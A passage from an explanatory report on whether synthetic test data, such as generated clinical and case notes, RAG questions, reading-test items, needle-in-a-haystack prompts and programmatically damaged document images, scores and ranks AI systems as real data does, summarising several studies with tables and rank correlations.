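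The missing email threads may be the most serious gap for testing. Like the handwritten corrections in the earlier example, they don't appear in the test at all, so reweighting can't account for a system's failures on them.

Test questions can have the same problem. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) found that generated questions covered a whole collection while real users kept asking about a few pages, so a system could score well and still fail on the pages those users needed.

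hamel.dev's *Are there scenarios where synthetic data may not be reliable?* (2025), a guide for developers, warns that LLMs often miss the quirks of legal filings, medical records and technical forms. It recommends real data wherever nobody can verify that the synthetic samples are realistic.

### Simple counts in veterinary records

Brundage's study shows how much an evaluator can learn without embeddings. The table covers only notes that contain personal data, and the real ones are from the set that the model used as its starting point:

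| Share of notes containing | Real notes | Synthetic notes |
|---|---|---|
| A person's name | 76.2% | 100% |
| An organisation | 10.2% | 19.0% |
| A date or time | 17.4% | 13.7% |
| A location | 6.4% | 1.5% |
| The same item more than once | 15.5% | 0% |

A screening program that looked only for people's names would flag every synthetic note with personal data but miss nearly a quarter of the real ones, in which the only personal data might be a date or the name of a clinic. A program that found an owner's name at the start of a note but missed it further down would also pass a test on the synthetic notes, since none of them repeats a name.

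The lack of repetition probably comes mostly from Brundage's program, not from how the model writes. The program required each placeholder to be unique within its template, which kept the labels simple but left no way to mention the same person twice. Allowing placeholders to repeat would be an easy fix.

Note length was harder to control. The model was told to keep each synthetic note within 30% of the length of the real note it started from, but the synthetic notes had a median of 36 words and the real ones 57. Shorter notes give a detector fewer chances to make mistakes, so this difference could make the test too easy.

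### Can people judge realism?

Lopes and Félix showed medical professionals and students a mixture of synthetic and real notes and collected two opinions on whether each of 71 notes looked real. The two readers agreed no more often than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa was −0.04, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

| Notes | Both readers said real | Readers disagreed | Both readers said synthetic |
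|---|---|---|---|
| 57 synthetic | 3 | 22 | 32 |
| 14 real | 2 | 8 | 4 |

Readers tended to judge notes synthetic even when they were real. When both readers agreed, they called 32 of 35 synthetic notes synthetic, but also four of the six real ones. Counting every vote, readers said "synthetic" 75% of the time for synthetic notes and 57% of the time for real ones.

These percentages are rough because there were so few real notes. The real notes were Brazilian, and one reader cited Brazilian words as a reason for calling one synthetic. A fairer comparison would have used real notes from Portugal.

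Lin and colleagues asked eight social workers to judge whether each of the same three notes was real or synthetic, and 15 of the 24 answers were right. Seven of the eight recognised a 152-word synthetic note, but seven also mistook a 73-word synthetic note for a real one. Several said that AI writing is too polished or includes too much, a rule that fails on a short, clipped note. With only three notes, the overall score depends mostly on which ones the researchers picked.

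A larger panel would give a more precise score, but it still couldn't detect missing variety, such as a lack of email threads, by judging notes one at a time. The social workers' comments on the content were more useful. For example, they noticed a housing referral that skipped a required step and a client history that gave the reason for seeking help only in the third note.

Automatic measures of quality can also mislead a tester. Lopes and Félix calculated perplexity, which measures how hard it is for a language model to predict a text. The synthetic notes had lower perplexity than the real ones in both models they used (68.3 against 82.6 in one, and 29.4 against 37.3 in the other). They treat this as a sign of coherent clinical writing, but it could equally mean that the synthetic notes lack the odd abbreviations and abrupt jumps that make real notes hard to read. If so, the synthetic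 notes scored better because they are an easier test.

### Why good training data can make a poor test

Many studies judge synthetic documents by training a system on them and testing it on real ones. Lin and colleagues did this with a classifier that identifies each client's main need from 18 categories. On real notes, its average F1 across the categories was 0.438 after training on 1,895 synthetic notes and 0.528 after training on 30,216 real notes, so the synthetic notes gave 83% of the score from real ones. The one-line notes gave 51%, but there were only 162 of them. With only 162 notes, the first kind gave 56%, so most of the difference came from the number of notes.

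These results are encouraging for training, but the classifier was tested on real notes. Anything important missing from the synthetic training notes would therefore cause errors and lower its score, as happened with childcare, a rare category in which the classifier trained on synthetic notes scored zero. When the test notes are also synthetic, the test can't reveal failures on anything they lack. For example, a system that can't handle email threads would not score lower if the test set contained none.

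Training can also succeed with a narrow set of examples. A few hundred typical notes about housing may teach a classifier most of what it needs to recognise the subject. But to estimate how often the classifier fails, a test also needs unusual notes, in known proportions.

Brundage's results show that usefulness for training isn't even a fixed property of the documents. The table gives the share of real notes in which a detector missed at least one piece of personal data. The synthetic notes make up about 90% of the training set in the first two rows of the last column and 95% in the third:

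| Use of synthetic notes in training | Real notes only | Mostly synthetic notes |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the real notes, with longer training | 6.32% | 4.02% |
| Added to the real notes, with equal training | 3.50% | 3.44% |
| Substituted for real notes | 3.64% | 5.45% |

The synthetic notes appear to help a lot in the first row, make almost no difference in the second and do harm in the third. Much of the apparent benefit came from training for longer, which repeating the real notes could also provide. The first result is also uncertain, because a repeat with five random starting points found a drop only from 3.81% to 3.49%. The synthetic notes never repeat a name, which would be a defect in a test no matter how much they helped in training.

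Better coverage of the real documents doesn't guarantee better training either. In a follow-up, Lin and colleagues changed how their program decides which facts a note leaves out. The share of real client histories with a synthetic one nearby rose from 23.7% to 27.7%. They then trained classifiers on notes generated with and without the change. Over three repetitions, the average F1 on real notes changed by +2.3, +0.5 and −0.1 points, which is too inconsistent to count as an improvement. A developer who judged the change by training results alone might have discarded it, even though the wider coverage could have made the notes a better test.

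Lin and colleagues list benchmarking as an intended use of their synthetic notes, but warn against validating a deployment-ready system on them alone. Doing so would require evidence that systems get similar scores and rankings on synthetic and real notes, which training results don't provide.

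## Do synthetic tests score and rank systems as real data does?

A direct way to check a synthetic test is to run several systems on both the test and real data and compare the scores. The scores can agree in level, in order, or in both. A hospital needs the right level to estimate how many names will leak, but only the right order to choose between two detectors. A test can rank the detectors correctly even if every score on it is 20 points too high.

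Kendall's tau measures agreement in order. Suppose five detectors finish in the order A, B, C, D, E on real letters and A, C, B, D, E on synthetic ones. Five detectors make ten pairs, and the two tests disagree only about B and C:

> tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs = (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8

Tau is 1 when two rankings match, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Five systems can be ranked in 120 ways, and five of these give a tau of at least 0.8, so an unrelated test would reach 0.8 about 4% of the time. With four systems, swapping one adjacent pair lowers tau to 0.67, and an unrelated test would reach that 17% of the time. Many comparisons involve only four to seven systems, so one high tau is weak evidence that a synthetic test ranks systems as real data does.

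Tau also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Swapping two detectors lowers tau by the same amount whether they are 0.1 or 20 points apart. Some studies instead use Spearman's rank correlation, which has the same range but depends on how many places each system moves. Spearman's correlation is 0.9 in the example.

### Retrieval settings and language models

Many companies have an assistant that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to answer questions from their own documents. It cuts the documents into chunks, searches for the chunks closest in meaning to the question, and passes them to a language model that writes the answer. The developer has to choose the search settings and the language model, often without real questions to test them with.

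Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, compared human and synthetic questions on four collections:

| Collection | Human questions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Written by paid workers about Wikipedia pages | 100 |
| ASQA | Ambiguous questions answered from Wikipedia | 100 |
| Launchpad | Real queries to an assistant for a software product | 94 |
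| Sales | Real queries to an assistant for sales documents | 99 |

For each collection, GPT-4o wrote 100 questions with answers, usually five for each of 20 documents. The first experiment used the same language model throughout and varied the search, giving the assistant one chunk, up to five, up to ten, or ten regardless of how poorly they matched the question. The second kept the search the same and compared five language models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model. The Llama model was unavailable for the Sales collection.

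The search settings ranked in mostly the same order on human and synthetic questions. On two measures of word overlap with the reference answer, tau averaged 0.84 and 0.67 across the collections. With four settings, 0.67 corresponds to one swapped pair per collection. Agreement on the ranking of the language models varied widely by collection and measure. Some tau values were low, and others were negative, which means that the synthetic questions reversed more pairs than they preserved.

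Van Elburg and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the synthetic questions are simpler and more specific than most human ones. One synthetic question asks which award an actor won at a particular film festival, while one human question asks how many state parks Virginia has, which depends on the year. Language models differ in how they handle vague questions, so removing the vagueness could change their order. The second is that GPT-4o wrote the synthetic questions and answers, which may favour its own style. A set of questions written by another model would test this, but the study used only GPT-4o to write them.

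The reference answers can't be the whole cause, because the rankings of language models also differed on the two measures that don't use reference answers.

An expert made the human answer keys for Launchpad and Sales by editing answers from the existing assistants, so the keys may favour models that write like those assistants. This is another possible explanation for a disagreement between the rankings, which doesn't always mean that the synthetic ranking is the wrong one.

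Chance also affects rankings. Suppose two models would answer 80% and 77% of users' questions correctly in the long run, and their errors are unrelated. On 100 questions, the worse model would score higher about 30% of the time, so two separate sets of 100 human questions would rank the pair differently roughly 42% of the time. The researchers could have measured how much disagreement is normal by splitting the human questions in half and comparing the rankings from each half. Lin and colleagues had such a baseline for their case notes because they also compared two samples of real notes.

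The agreement about search settings also has a simple explanation. More chunks generally gave better answers on both kinds of question, so any test that detected this would put the settings in nearly the same order.

One measure of the search itself did rank the settings differently on synthetic and human questions, with an average tau of only 0.08. It uses a language model to judge whether the search puts useful chunks near the top. On synthetic questions, all four settings scored well because the best-matching chunk usually contained the answer. On most of the human sets, the one-chunk setting did clearly worse. A developer using this measure with only synthetic questions could conclude that one chunk is enough.

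### Two reading tests remade by a language model

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) asked whether a language model could replace the people who write difficult test questions. They had GPT-4-Turbo make new versions of two reading tests based on Wikipedia passages. DROP's questions require counting, comparing or adding numbers in a passage. CondaQA's questions are about what a negation implies. In one passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use his guitar afterwards. CondaQA also has edited versions of each passage. In one edit of this passage, the guitar is among the things destroyed, so a model has to follow what the exception covers to get both versions right.

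The instructions given to human writers worked badly as prompts. The researchers got better results by having the model write eight questions per passage and then use a series of checks to pick one. One of the researchers judged that about 73% of the CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions in the final samples followed the original guidelines.

Sixteen language researchers then compared human-written and generated questions without being told which were which. They judged 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, against 58.1% of the human-written ones. For DROP, the figures were 81.2% and 78.1%. With about 30 questions per test, these differences are too small to show that the generated questions are more valid, but a reviewer checking for validity would have had no reason to reject the generated questions.

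The scores of five language models were less reassuring. For CondaQA the table shows accuracy on the unedited passages, and for DROP it shows an F1 based on the words shared with the correct answer:

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
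| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions. On DROP, scores rose by 17 to 24 points, but the models stayed in the same order (tau = 1). On CondaQA, the increases were smaller but uneven, and the ranking changed (tau = −0.2), with GPT-4o moving from last place to first.

Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models. The CondaQA result supports this, but the generated set has only 59 unedited passages. Each answer counts for 1.7 points, and the top four models are within three answers of each other, so another 59 questions could easily put them in a different order.

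The model that wrote the questions may also have influenced the ranking. On CondaQA's stricter measure, a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for the original passage and all three edited versions. The three OpenAI models gained 6 to 10.5 points on the generated questions by this measure, while Qwen lost one point and Llama lost about 15, falling from first place to last. One would expect this if GPT-4-Turbo's questions suited models from the same company. But only 44 generated questions count towards this measure, and the pattern doesn't appear on DROP, where Llama gained the most.

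The generated DROP questions may not be as easy as the table suggests, because the human questions they are compared with come from an unusually hard subset. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on that subset but 83.1 on 1,000 ordinary DROP questions, close to its 84.8 on the generated ones. The researchers also kept a generated question only if at least two of three people gave the same answer, which would tend to remove hard questions along with ambiguous ones. This check took 1,242 answers and cost $1,744, so even the cheap method needed a good deal of human work.

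### How strong is the evidence of agreement?

Some studies report that their synthetic data gives similar results to real data. How strong this evidence is depends on how small a difference the comparison could have detected.

*EnterpriseRAG* tests how well language models follow complicated instructions when the documents they receive are irrelevant, incomplete or contradictory. Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) started from real company queries in China, but found only 27 cases in which the retrieved documents contradicted each other. They used a language model to write contradictory passages for another 282. These are the average scores of 13 models on the two kinds of case:

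| Measure | Natural conflicts | Synthetic conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the conflict | 36.0% | 32.2% |
| Followed every instruction | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| Share of claims supported by the documents | 82.7% | 68.4% |

The researchers count the two sets as equivalent on a measure if the 95% confidence interval for the difference lies within 20 percentage points of zero. The first two measures pass, but the margin is so wide that the second could hardly have failed. Even if no model had followed every instruction on any synthetic case, the difference would have been only 16 points. On the first measure, if models had pointed out synthetic conflicts half as often as natural ones, the difference would have been 18 points, still within the margin.

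The comparison is also limited by having only 27 natural cases. A single case changes the rate by 3.7 points, about the same as the difference the researchers found in how often models pointed out conflicts. For a single model, the natural and synthetic rates could differ by about 19 points by chance alone. Averaging over 13 models reduces this error, but only to the extent that they fail on different cases. The researchers' significance test treats the models as the sample, so it doesn't account for the error from drawing only 27 cases.

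The third measure shows a clear difference, which Miao and colleagues attribute to the engineered contradictions. The difference suggests that the synthetic cases do change how models answer. The comparison also averages over all the models, so it provides no evidence that they would rank in the same order on both kinds of conflict.

In *PII-Bench*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared how systems rank on synthetic and real data. Their test has 2,842 synthetic samples, each with a description of one or more invented people and a query about them. A system has to find all the personal data and then decide which of it is needed to answer the query, so that it can mask the rest. The researchers also made 100 real test cases from public profiles of 20 well-known AI researchers. For finding personal data, they report a Spearman correlation of 0.988 between the real cases and the synthetic descriptions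 of one person.

The table shows F1 for the five large models they tested. An item counts only if the model also assigns it to the right person and gives it the right type. The last column is for synthetic texts that merge five descriptions and mention seven or eight people on average:

| Model | Synthetic, one person | Real profiles | Synthetic, many people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.658 |
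| GPT-4o | 0.893 | 0.912 | 0.715 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.881 | 0.901 | 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.866 | 0.884 | 0.647 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.858 | 0.887 | 0.910 |

Only Qwen and Claude swap ranks between the first two columns, which gives a tau of 0.8, good agreement for models with such close scores. Two small models in the study scored at least seven points lower and came last on both sets, which raises the correlation without making the test harder to pass.

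The 100 real cases for finding personal data use only 20 profiles, because several queries share each profile. If a model's F1 typically varies by 10 points from one profile to another, its average over 20 profiles has a standard error of 2.2 points. The comparison could then miss a real difference of four or five points. All seven models scored 1 to 3 points higher on the real profiles. These profiles may have been slightly easier, but every model read the same 20, so chance could also explain the higher scores.

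The choice of profiles matters more than their number. Public profiles of researchers list employers, degrees and supervisors, but rarely the bank details, phone numbers or medical conditions that the synthetic descriptions can include. The people are also famous enough to have appeared in the models' training data. The results may hold for other professional biographies, but they provide little evidence about patients' letters.

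The check also covers only texts that each describe one person. The rankings in the first and last columns of the table have a tau of −0.4, and Claude moves from fifth place to first. Most of the change comes from assigning items to the wrong person or type. If the score ignores both kinds of error, DeepSeek gets 0.945 on the texts with many people. A company whose documents mention several people might therefore choose the wrong model from the first column, even though Shen and colleagues' real data agrees with that column.

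### A sentence hidden in a long document

Developers of language models that accept very long inputs often test them by hiding a short sentence in a long text and asking for the fact it contains. The task is known as a needle in a haystack, and the needle usually comes from a template. Agrawal, Dang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Multilingual Long-Context Models for Retrieval and Reasoning*, used this one:

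> The special magic {{city}} number is: {{number}}

The researchers filled the slots in a sentence with one of 69 cities and a random seven-digit number, then put the sentence at one of five depths in a series of BBC news articles. With this method, the developer knows the answer, controls its position and can make the text as long as the model allows. To make the task harder, they hid three such sentences and asked for the largest number. The best models' accuracy in English fell from about 96% with one sentence to 40% with three. In Somali it fell from about 36% to zero.

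In *HELMET*, Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied whether needle tests predict performance on more realistic work. They ran 59 models on tasks such as summarising legal cases, answering questions about novels, sorting search results by relevance and answering questions with citations. Across 35 of the models, no realistic task had a Spearman correlation above 0.8 with the basic needle test.

The main reason is that most models scored either nearly 100% or nearly zero on the needle test, which can't separate models with the same score. These are results for five models on inputs of about 130,000 tokens, with all scores out of 100:

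| Model | Needle | Questions over retrieved passages | Sorting by relevance | Answers with citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 70.2 | 50.0 | 44.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2 | 71.1 | 59.7 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 59.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2 57B | 36.0 | 12.7 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

Gemini and Qwen have almost the same needle score, but Gemini is one of the two best models on the other tasks and Qwen is the worst. The two Llama models have perfect needle scores but almost never produce good citations.

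Harder synthetic tasks predicted realistic performance better. One surrounds the needle with similar sentences containing other numbers, so that a model has to pick out the right one. The best predictor was question answering over retrieved passages, which Yen and colleagues recommend for quick checks during development. This task is partly artificial too, because although people wrote the questions and the passages come from Wikipedia, the researchers assembled each input from one or two passages containing the answer and many others that a search engine had found for the same question. The task seems to predict better because the wrong passages are relevant enough to be mistaken for the right ones. Developers can create that difficulty without finding a naturally long document.

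A correlation of 0.8 should also be compared with the correlations between realistic tasks. In *HELMET*, several of these were low, particularly those between answering with citations and the other categories. A model that summarises well may cite badly, so even a test on real documents can rank systems wrongly if its task differs from the one that matters to the company.

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) compared synthetic tests with a task that requires reading whole novels. People who had read recently published books wrote 1,001 pairs of claims about them, one true and one false. A model gets credit only if it judges both claims correctly, so random guessing scores 25%. GPT-4-Turbo scored 100% on a basic needle-in-a-haystack test, which asks a model to find a fact planted in a long text, but judged only 40.2% of the pairs correctly. Human readers who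 checked a sample agreed with 97% of the labels on individual claims.

Combining evidence across a whole book is only part of the difficulty. Even when one or two sentences were enough to check a claim, the models judged only 59.8% of the pairs correctly on average. The key sentence in a novel resembles thousands of others, so it doesn't stand out the way a sentence about a city's magic number does in an unrelated text.

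The same study also contains evidence that some skill carries over. Five of its models had published scores on RULER, a set of synthetic tasks that includes several kinds of needle test along with tracing and counting tasks:

| Model | RULER | Pairs of claims about novels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94.4% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 81.2% | 40.2% |
| Command R | 76.0% | 19.6% |
| Command R+ | 63.1% | 17.3% |
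| Phi-3-mini | 43.3% | 9.3% |

The models score far lower on the novels but rank in the same order. The last three did worse than guessing, which weakens the evidence of agreement. With a simpler prompt, Phi-3-mini moved ahead of Command R+. Still, RULER correctly separated the two models that could do some of the task from the three that couldn't. Agrawal and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that performance on synthetic retrieval tasks partly carries over to real data.

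All these models are from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would score much higher. That makes the basic needle test even less useful for ranking, since more models reach 100%. More recent synthetic tests, such as Roig's with its trap questions, are hard enough that models' scores differ widely. But Roig's scores all come from generated documents, so they don't show whether the models would rank in the same order on real ones.

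In the 2025 and 2026 studies of shorter tasks, synthetic questions gave similar results to human-written ones in comparisons of search settings and on the DROP dataset, but different results in comparisons of language models and on the CondaQA dataset.

### When the order survives

The mixed results make more sense if one looks at how much a synthetic test raises or lowers each system's score. For two systems A and B:

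> gap in the synthetic test = gap on real data + (change in A's score − change in B's score)

If the synthetic test is easier for both systems by the same amount, the term in brackets is zero and the ranking stays the same, however wrong the scores are. The ranking changes only when the term favours the worse system by more than the real gap between the two.

Two of the studies give enough figures to compare the uneven change with the real gaps, on three tests in all. Human-written questions stand in for real data in the first two rows, and the last row covers only the five large models:

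| Test | Range of scores on human or real data | Largest difference in score change between two models | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 23.8 points | 7.5 points | 1 |
| CondaQA | 11.2 points | 13.9 points | −0.2 |
| *PII-Bench*, one person | 3.9 points | 1.1 points | 0.8 |

On DROP, the models' scores were far apart, and the generated questions raised them all by similar amounts. On CondaQA, the generated questions raised some models' scores more than others, and these differences were larger than the whole range of the models' scores, so they could reorder all the models. In *PII-Bench*, only Claude and Qwen changed places, and they were 0.3 points apart on the real profiles. Some of the variation in how much scores changed is due to chance, but a developer choosing a model from one small test faces that too.

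The same explanation fits the RAG study. When only the number of chunks varies, the same language model writes every answer, so any advantage its style has on synthetic questions applies to all the settings. When the language models differ, so do their styles and their ways of handling vague questions, and synthetic questions can favour some models more than others. The reversal between Privacy Filter and GPT-4o on two synthetic collections may have a similar cause, since differences in scoring and labelling rules can lower one detector's score more than the other's.

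Synthetic questions still aren't always safe for comparing search settings. The measure with a tau of 0.08 failed because the synthetic questions were so easy to match to a document that one chunk was usually enough, which removed the difficulty that separates a narrow search from a wide one.

Before relying on a synthetic ranking, a developer should therefore ask whether the test's artificial features affect the systems differently. If two versions of the same detector differ only in how they handle phone numbers, and the synthetic phone numbers are realistic, the ranking is probably right even if the letters around them are stilted. If two companies' language models score within a few points of each other, and one of the models wrote the test, the synthetic ranking is weak evidence. Running both models on some real documents, or on real reports with replaced values, would show whether the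 gap remains.

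## What is missed when test documents are never printed, scanned or photographed?

Most of the tests described so far gave systems clean text. In practice, many documents arrive as scans or phone photos, which a system has to read first. Tests on clean text miss errors in this step, such as a misread surname or a skipped line. Some developers therefore generate images of whole pages and use software to damage them, and a few research teams have printed test pages and photographed them.

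### Generating invoices from real layouts

A template for a page has to fix where each value goes on the paper as well as in the text. Šimsa, Šulc and colleagues (2023), in *DocILE Benchmark for Document Information Localization and Extraction*, describe a generator of this kind. They collected 6,680 real invoices and similar papers from public archives and sorted them into 1,152 groups by layout, meaning the position of each type of field. They then made synthetic ones in five steps:

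1. They picked 100 one-page documents, each from a different layout group.
2. People annotated everything on those pages, including labels, values, notes and borders, with its position, category and text.
3. A program filled the value areas with invented names, addresses, account numbers and so on, some of them from Mimesis, a fake-data library like Faker.
4. The program varied the fonts, text sizes and border styles and shifted the contents slightly.
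5. It wrote each page as HTML, the language of web pages, and converted it to a PDF.

The program produced 100,000 invoices, about 1,000 per layout. It copies labels from the real page, so if a supplier prints "Balance due" at the bottom right, the synthetic invoices have it there too. This is valuable because systems that extract fields rely heavily on labels and positions.

But the synthetic invoices use a fixed set of 100 layouts, which cover less than 9% of the groups. By the proportions that Šimsa and colleagues give for their real test set, only about 30% of its documents share a layout with any synthetic one. They intended the synthetic invoices for training, and a test built from them would not cover the layouts of the other 70%. At the within-template correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier, the 100,000 invoices would provide about as much information as 200 independent documents. The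 annotators also skipped papers with handwritten key information, so the generator has no example of an invoice with a total filled in by pen.

*DocDjinn* (Lamott, Saifullah and colleagues, 2026) avoids a fixed set of layouts by showing a few real pages to a vision-language model (an LLM that also accepts images), which writes the HTML for new pages in a similar style. A second model draws handwriting into marked areas, and a program adds stamps, logos and barcodes. Systems trained only on these documents reached 70.8% of the performance of the same systems trained on real ones. This is only indirect evidence about tests, because good training documents can still make a poor test.

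They kept only the nine handwriting styles that text-recognition software could read best, which cut its character errors from about 19% to 9%. This suits training better than testing, because clear handwriting keeps the labels reliable, but a test also needs handwriting that is hard to read.

### Adding damage by program

A generated page looks as if it had never left the computer. Open-source tools such as Genalog and Augraphy make it look worn or badly scanned by changing its pixels. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), which introduces a test set called PureDocBench, lists 15 basic operations. These are five of them at the default strength:

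| Damage | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Slanted page | Rotates the image by up to 3.1 degrees |
| Low resolution | Shrinks the image to 72% of its size and enlarges it again |
| Spreading ink | Thickens the letters and blends them towards grey |
| Uneven lighting | Varies the brightness by up to 24% across the page |
| Folds | Draws two creases with shading along them |

Other programs imitate fax machines, dirty photocopiers and bleed-through, where print on the back of a sheet shows on the front. The words stay the same, so the answer key remains valid. If the key also records where each field is, the program has to adjust those positions when it rotates or bends the image. A developer can add one kind of damage at a time, at any strength, and rerun the test with almost no extra effort.

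A program that simulates photos of documents adds only the damage its developer thought of. In *An Automatic Reader of Identity Documents*, Attivissimo, Giaquinto and colleagues (2019) tested their system on 1,000 simulated photos of Italian identity papers. A program filled in the templates, put each card on a textured background, tilted it, changed the contrast and brightness, and added noise and compression. The system found the card's corners in 68.57% of the images and correctly read 92.72% of the text fields in those images, or about 64% of all fields.

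The simulation doesn't add glare from a lamp or a thumb over the card. The researchers used real images, which they had cropped by hand, to test only one step, recognising the type of card. Attivissimo and colleagues left full tests on real photos for later, so the 64% could be well above or below what customers would have experienced.

### Photographing the same page

Suppose a system reads 95% of the fields correctly on clean generated invoices and 75% on customers' photos of real ones. The gap may come from harder layouts and wording in the customers' invoices, or from the photography. To find out, the developer can print the generated invoices and photograph them as customers would. If the score drops to 80%, photography accounts for 15 of the 20 points, and the content probably accounts for the other five. The clean and photographed versions have the same words, layout and answer key,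 so the drop between them doesn't come from harder content.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *WildDoc*, did this with three existing sets of questions about documents, charts and tables. They printed each page and photographed it four times, indoors or outdoors, in good or bad light, from various angles, and sometimes creased or bent. Inspectors checked that each photo still showed the answer and sent back those that didn't. The result was more than 12,000 photos. These are scores out of 100 for five of the 20 models:

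| Model | Documents, original | Documents, photo | Charts, original | Charts, photo | Tables, original | Tables, photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-pro | 96.9 | 77.3 | 89.1 | 79.5 | 82.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95.5 | 80.3 | 89.5 | 66.5 | 83.2 | 64.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4 | 54.3 | 90.8 | 37.1 | 82.1 | 45.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.4 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 30.6 | 80.0 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 63.2 | 86.7 | 30.3 | 75.7 | 54.4 |

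Qwen and Claude scored 0.1 points apart on the original documents but 26 points apart on photos of them. People answering 1,000 of the questions scored 98.1% on the originals and 97.2% on the photos, so a careful reader could still find the information in the photos.

GPT-4o lost 35.3 points on average, but it lost 56.4 on charts. Without charts, its average loss would be about 25 points. The check with human readers didn't include charts, so it can't show whether the photos made charts harder for people too.

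Doubao's accuracy also varied between the four photos of each page. It answered the table questions correctly 64.6% of the time, but only 41.2% of them correctly from all four photos. It must therefore have answered at least 31% of the questions correctly from some photos and incorrectly from others. Some of this variation may be randomness in the model's answers, but none of it can come from the content, which is the same in all four photos.

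GPT-4o's loss also varied with the kind of photo, from about 34 points on wrinkled, creased or bent paper to only 9 on photos of a screen. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to the many simulated screen photos available for training. All these models are now old, and later studies give a better idea of current performance.

### Scans, tilted photos and software that flattens the page

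Later studies test document parsing, which means turning a page image into text, tables and formulas in the right order. Several start from OmniDocBench, a public collection of pages with answer keys. In *DocPTBench*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured errors by edit distance, roughly the share of characters that someone would have to change to correct the output. Edit distance rose on photographed pages by an average of 18 percentage points for general models and 25 for specialised parsers.

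These figures are weaker evidence about real photos than they appear, because 981 of the 1,381 "photographed" images are simulations and the other 400 are real photos of only 100 pages. The averages pool the two kinds, so they can't show whether simulated photos are as hard as real ones.

Du and colleagues also ran all the photographed images through commercial software that flattens a curved or tilted page. One parser, PaddleOCR-VL, had an error of 10.5% on the English originals, 37.5% on the photographed versions and 15.9% after flattening. Most of the added error therefore came from the page's shape, which the software could largely correct. A company that already uses such software should include it in the test, or the test will overstate the system's errors. *DocIntent* (2026) tests a similar approach on photos from *WildDoc*, with tools that remove blur, shadows and screen patterns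 before a model answers.

Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Real5-OmniDocBench*, used only real captures. They printed all 1,355 pages of a newer version of the collection and captured each one in five ways: scanned, bent, photographed from a screen, badly lit and tilted. These are scores out of 100 for five of the systems:

| System | Scanned | Photographed at a tilt |
|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 94.74 | 92.66 |
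| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | 89.59 | 61.28 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 89.47 | 89.45 |
| PP-StructureV3 | 84.68 | 37.98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.43 | 75.00 |

A developer who tested only on scans would think DeepSeek-OCR 2 and Gemini-3 Pro were equally good. The difference between them on tilted photos matters more when more customers send such photos.

Baidu made both PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 and the test, so the model's lead has the home-dataset problem described earlier, though its stability could still be real. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PaddleOCR-VL-1.5*, report that the previous version scored 94.5 on the original pages and 92.05 on the captured ones. They had used simulated phone-photo distortions to train the part that finds text on the page, so programmed damage may have helped the model cope with real photos. *Towards Real-World Document Parsing via Realistic Scene Synthesis and Document-Aware Training*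 (2026) describes another photographed copy of OmniDocBench, made by photographing pages either on screens or on paper that had been folded and crumpled. A second copy from outside Baidu could help check the result.

### Programmed damage compared with real capture

PureDocBench allows the most direct comparison because it has three versions of each of its 1,475 pages. An LLM wrote the pages as HTML, and the answer key comes from the same code. The clean version is the page as a browser displays it. For the second, a program added one of ten types of damage. The third is a real capture: a phone photo of a printout or photocopy, a photo of a screen, or a screenshot compressed as it would be on social media.

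Across 58 models, programmed damage lowered the score by 3.34 points on average and real capture by 11.61. These are the six models with the best scores on clean pages:

| Model | Clean | Programmed damage | Real capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleOCR | 87.16 | 79.40 | 69.08 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 83.04 | 81.03 | 74.99 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.99 | 72.94 | 75.27 |
| OvisOCR2 | 81.53 | 77.29 | 66.49 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 80.45 | 78.86 | 73.59 |
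| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 79.97 | 79.11 | 75.73 |

The best model on clean pages comes fifth on real captures, and the sixth comes first. For these six models, the rankings on clean pages and real captures have a Kendall's tau of −0.33. Rankings on pages with programmed damage match those on real captures only slightly better, with a tau of 0.07. Close competitors like these six are hard to rank consistently, but big differences do survive. OpenOCR, the weakest of the 58 models, comes last on clean pages, digitally damaged pages and real captures.

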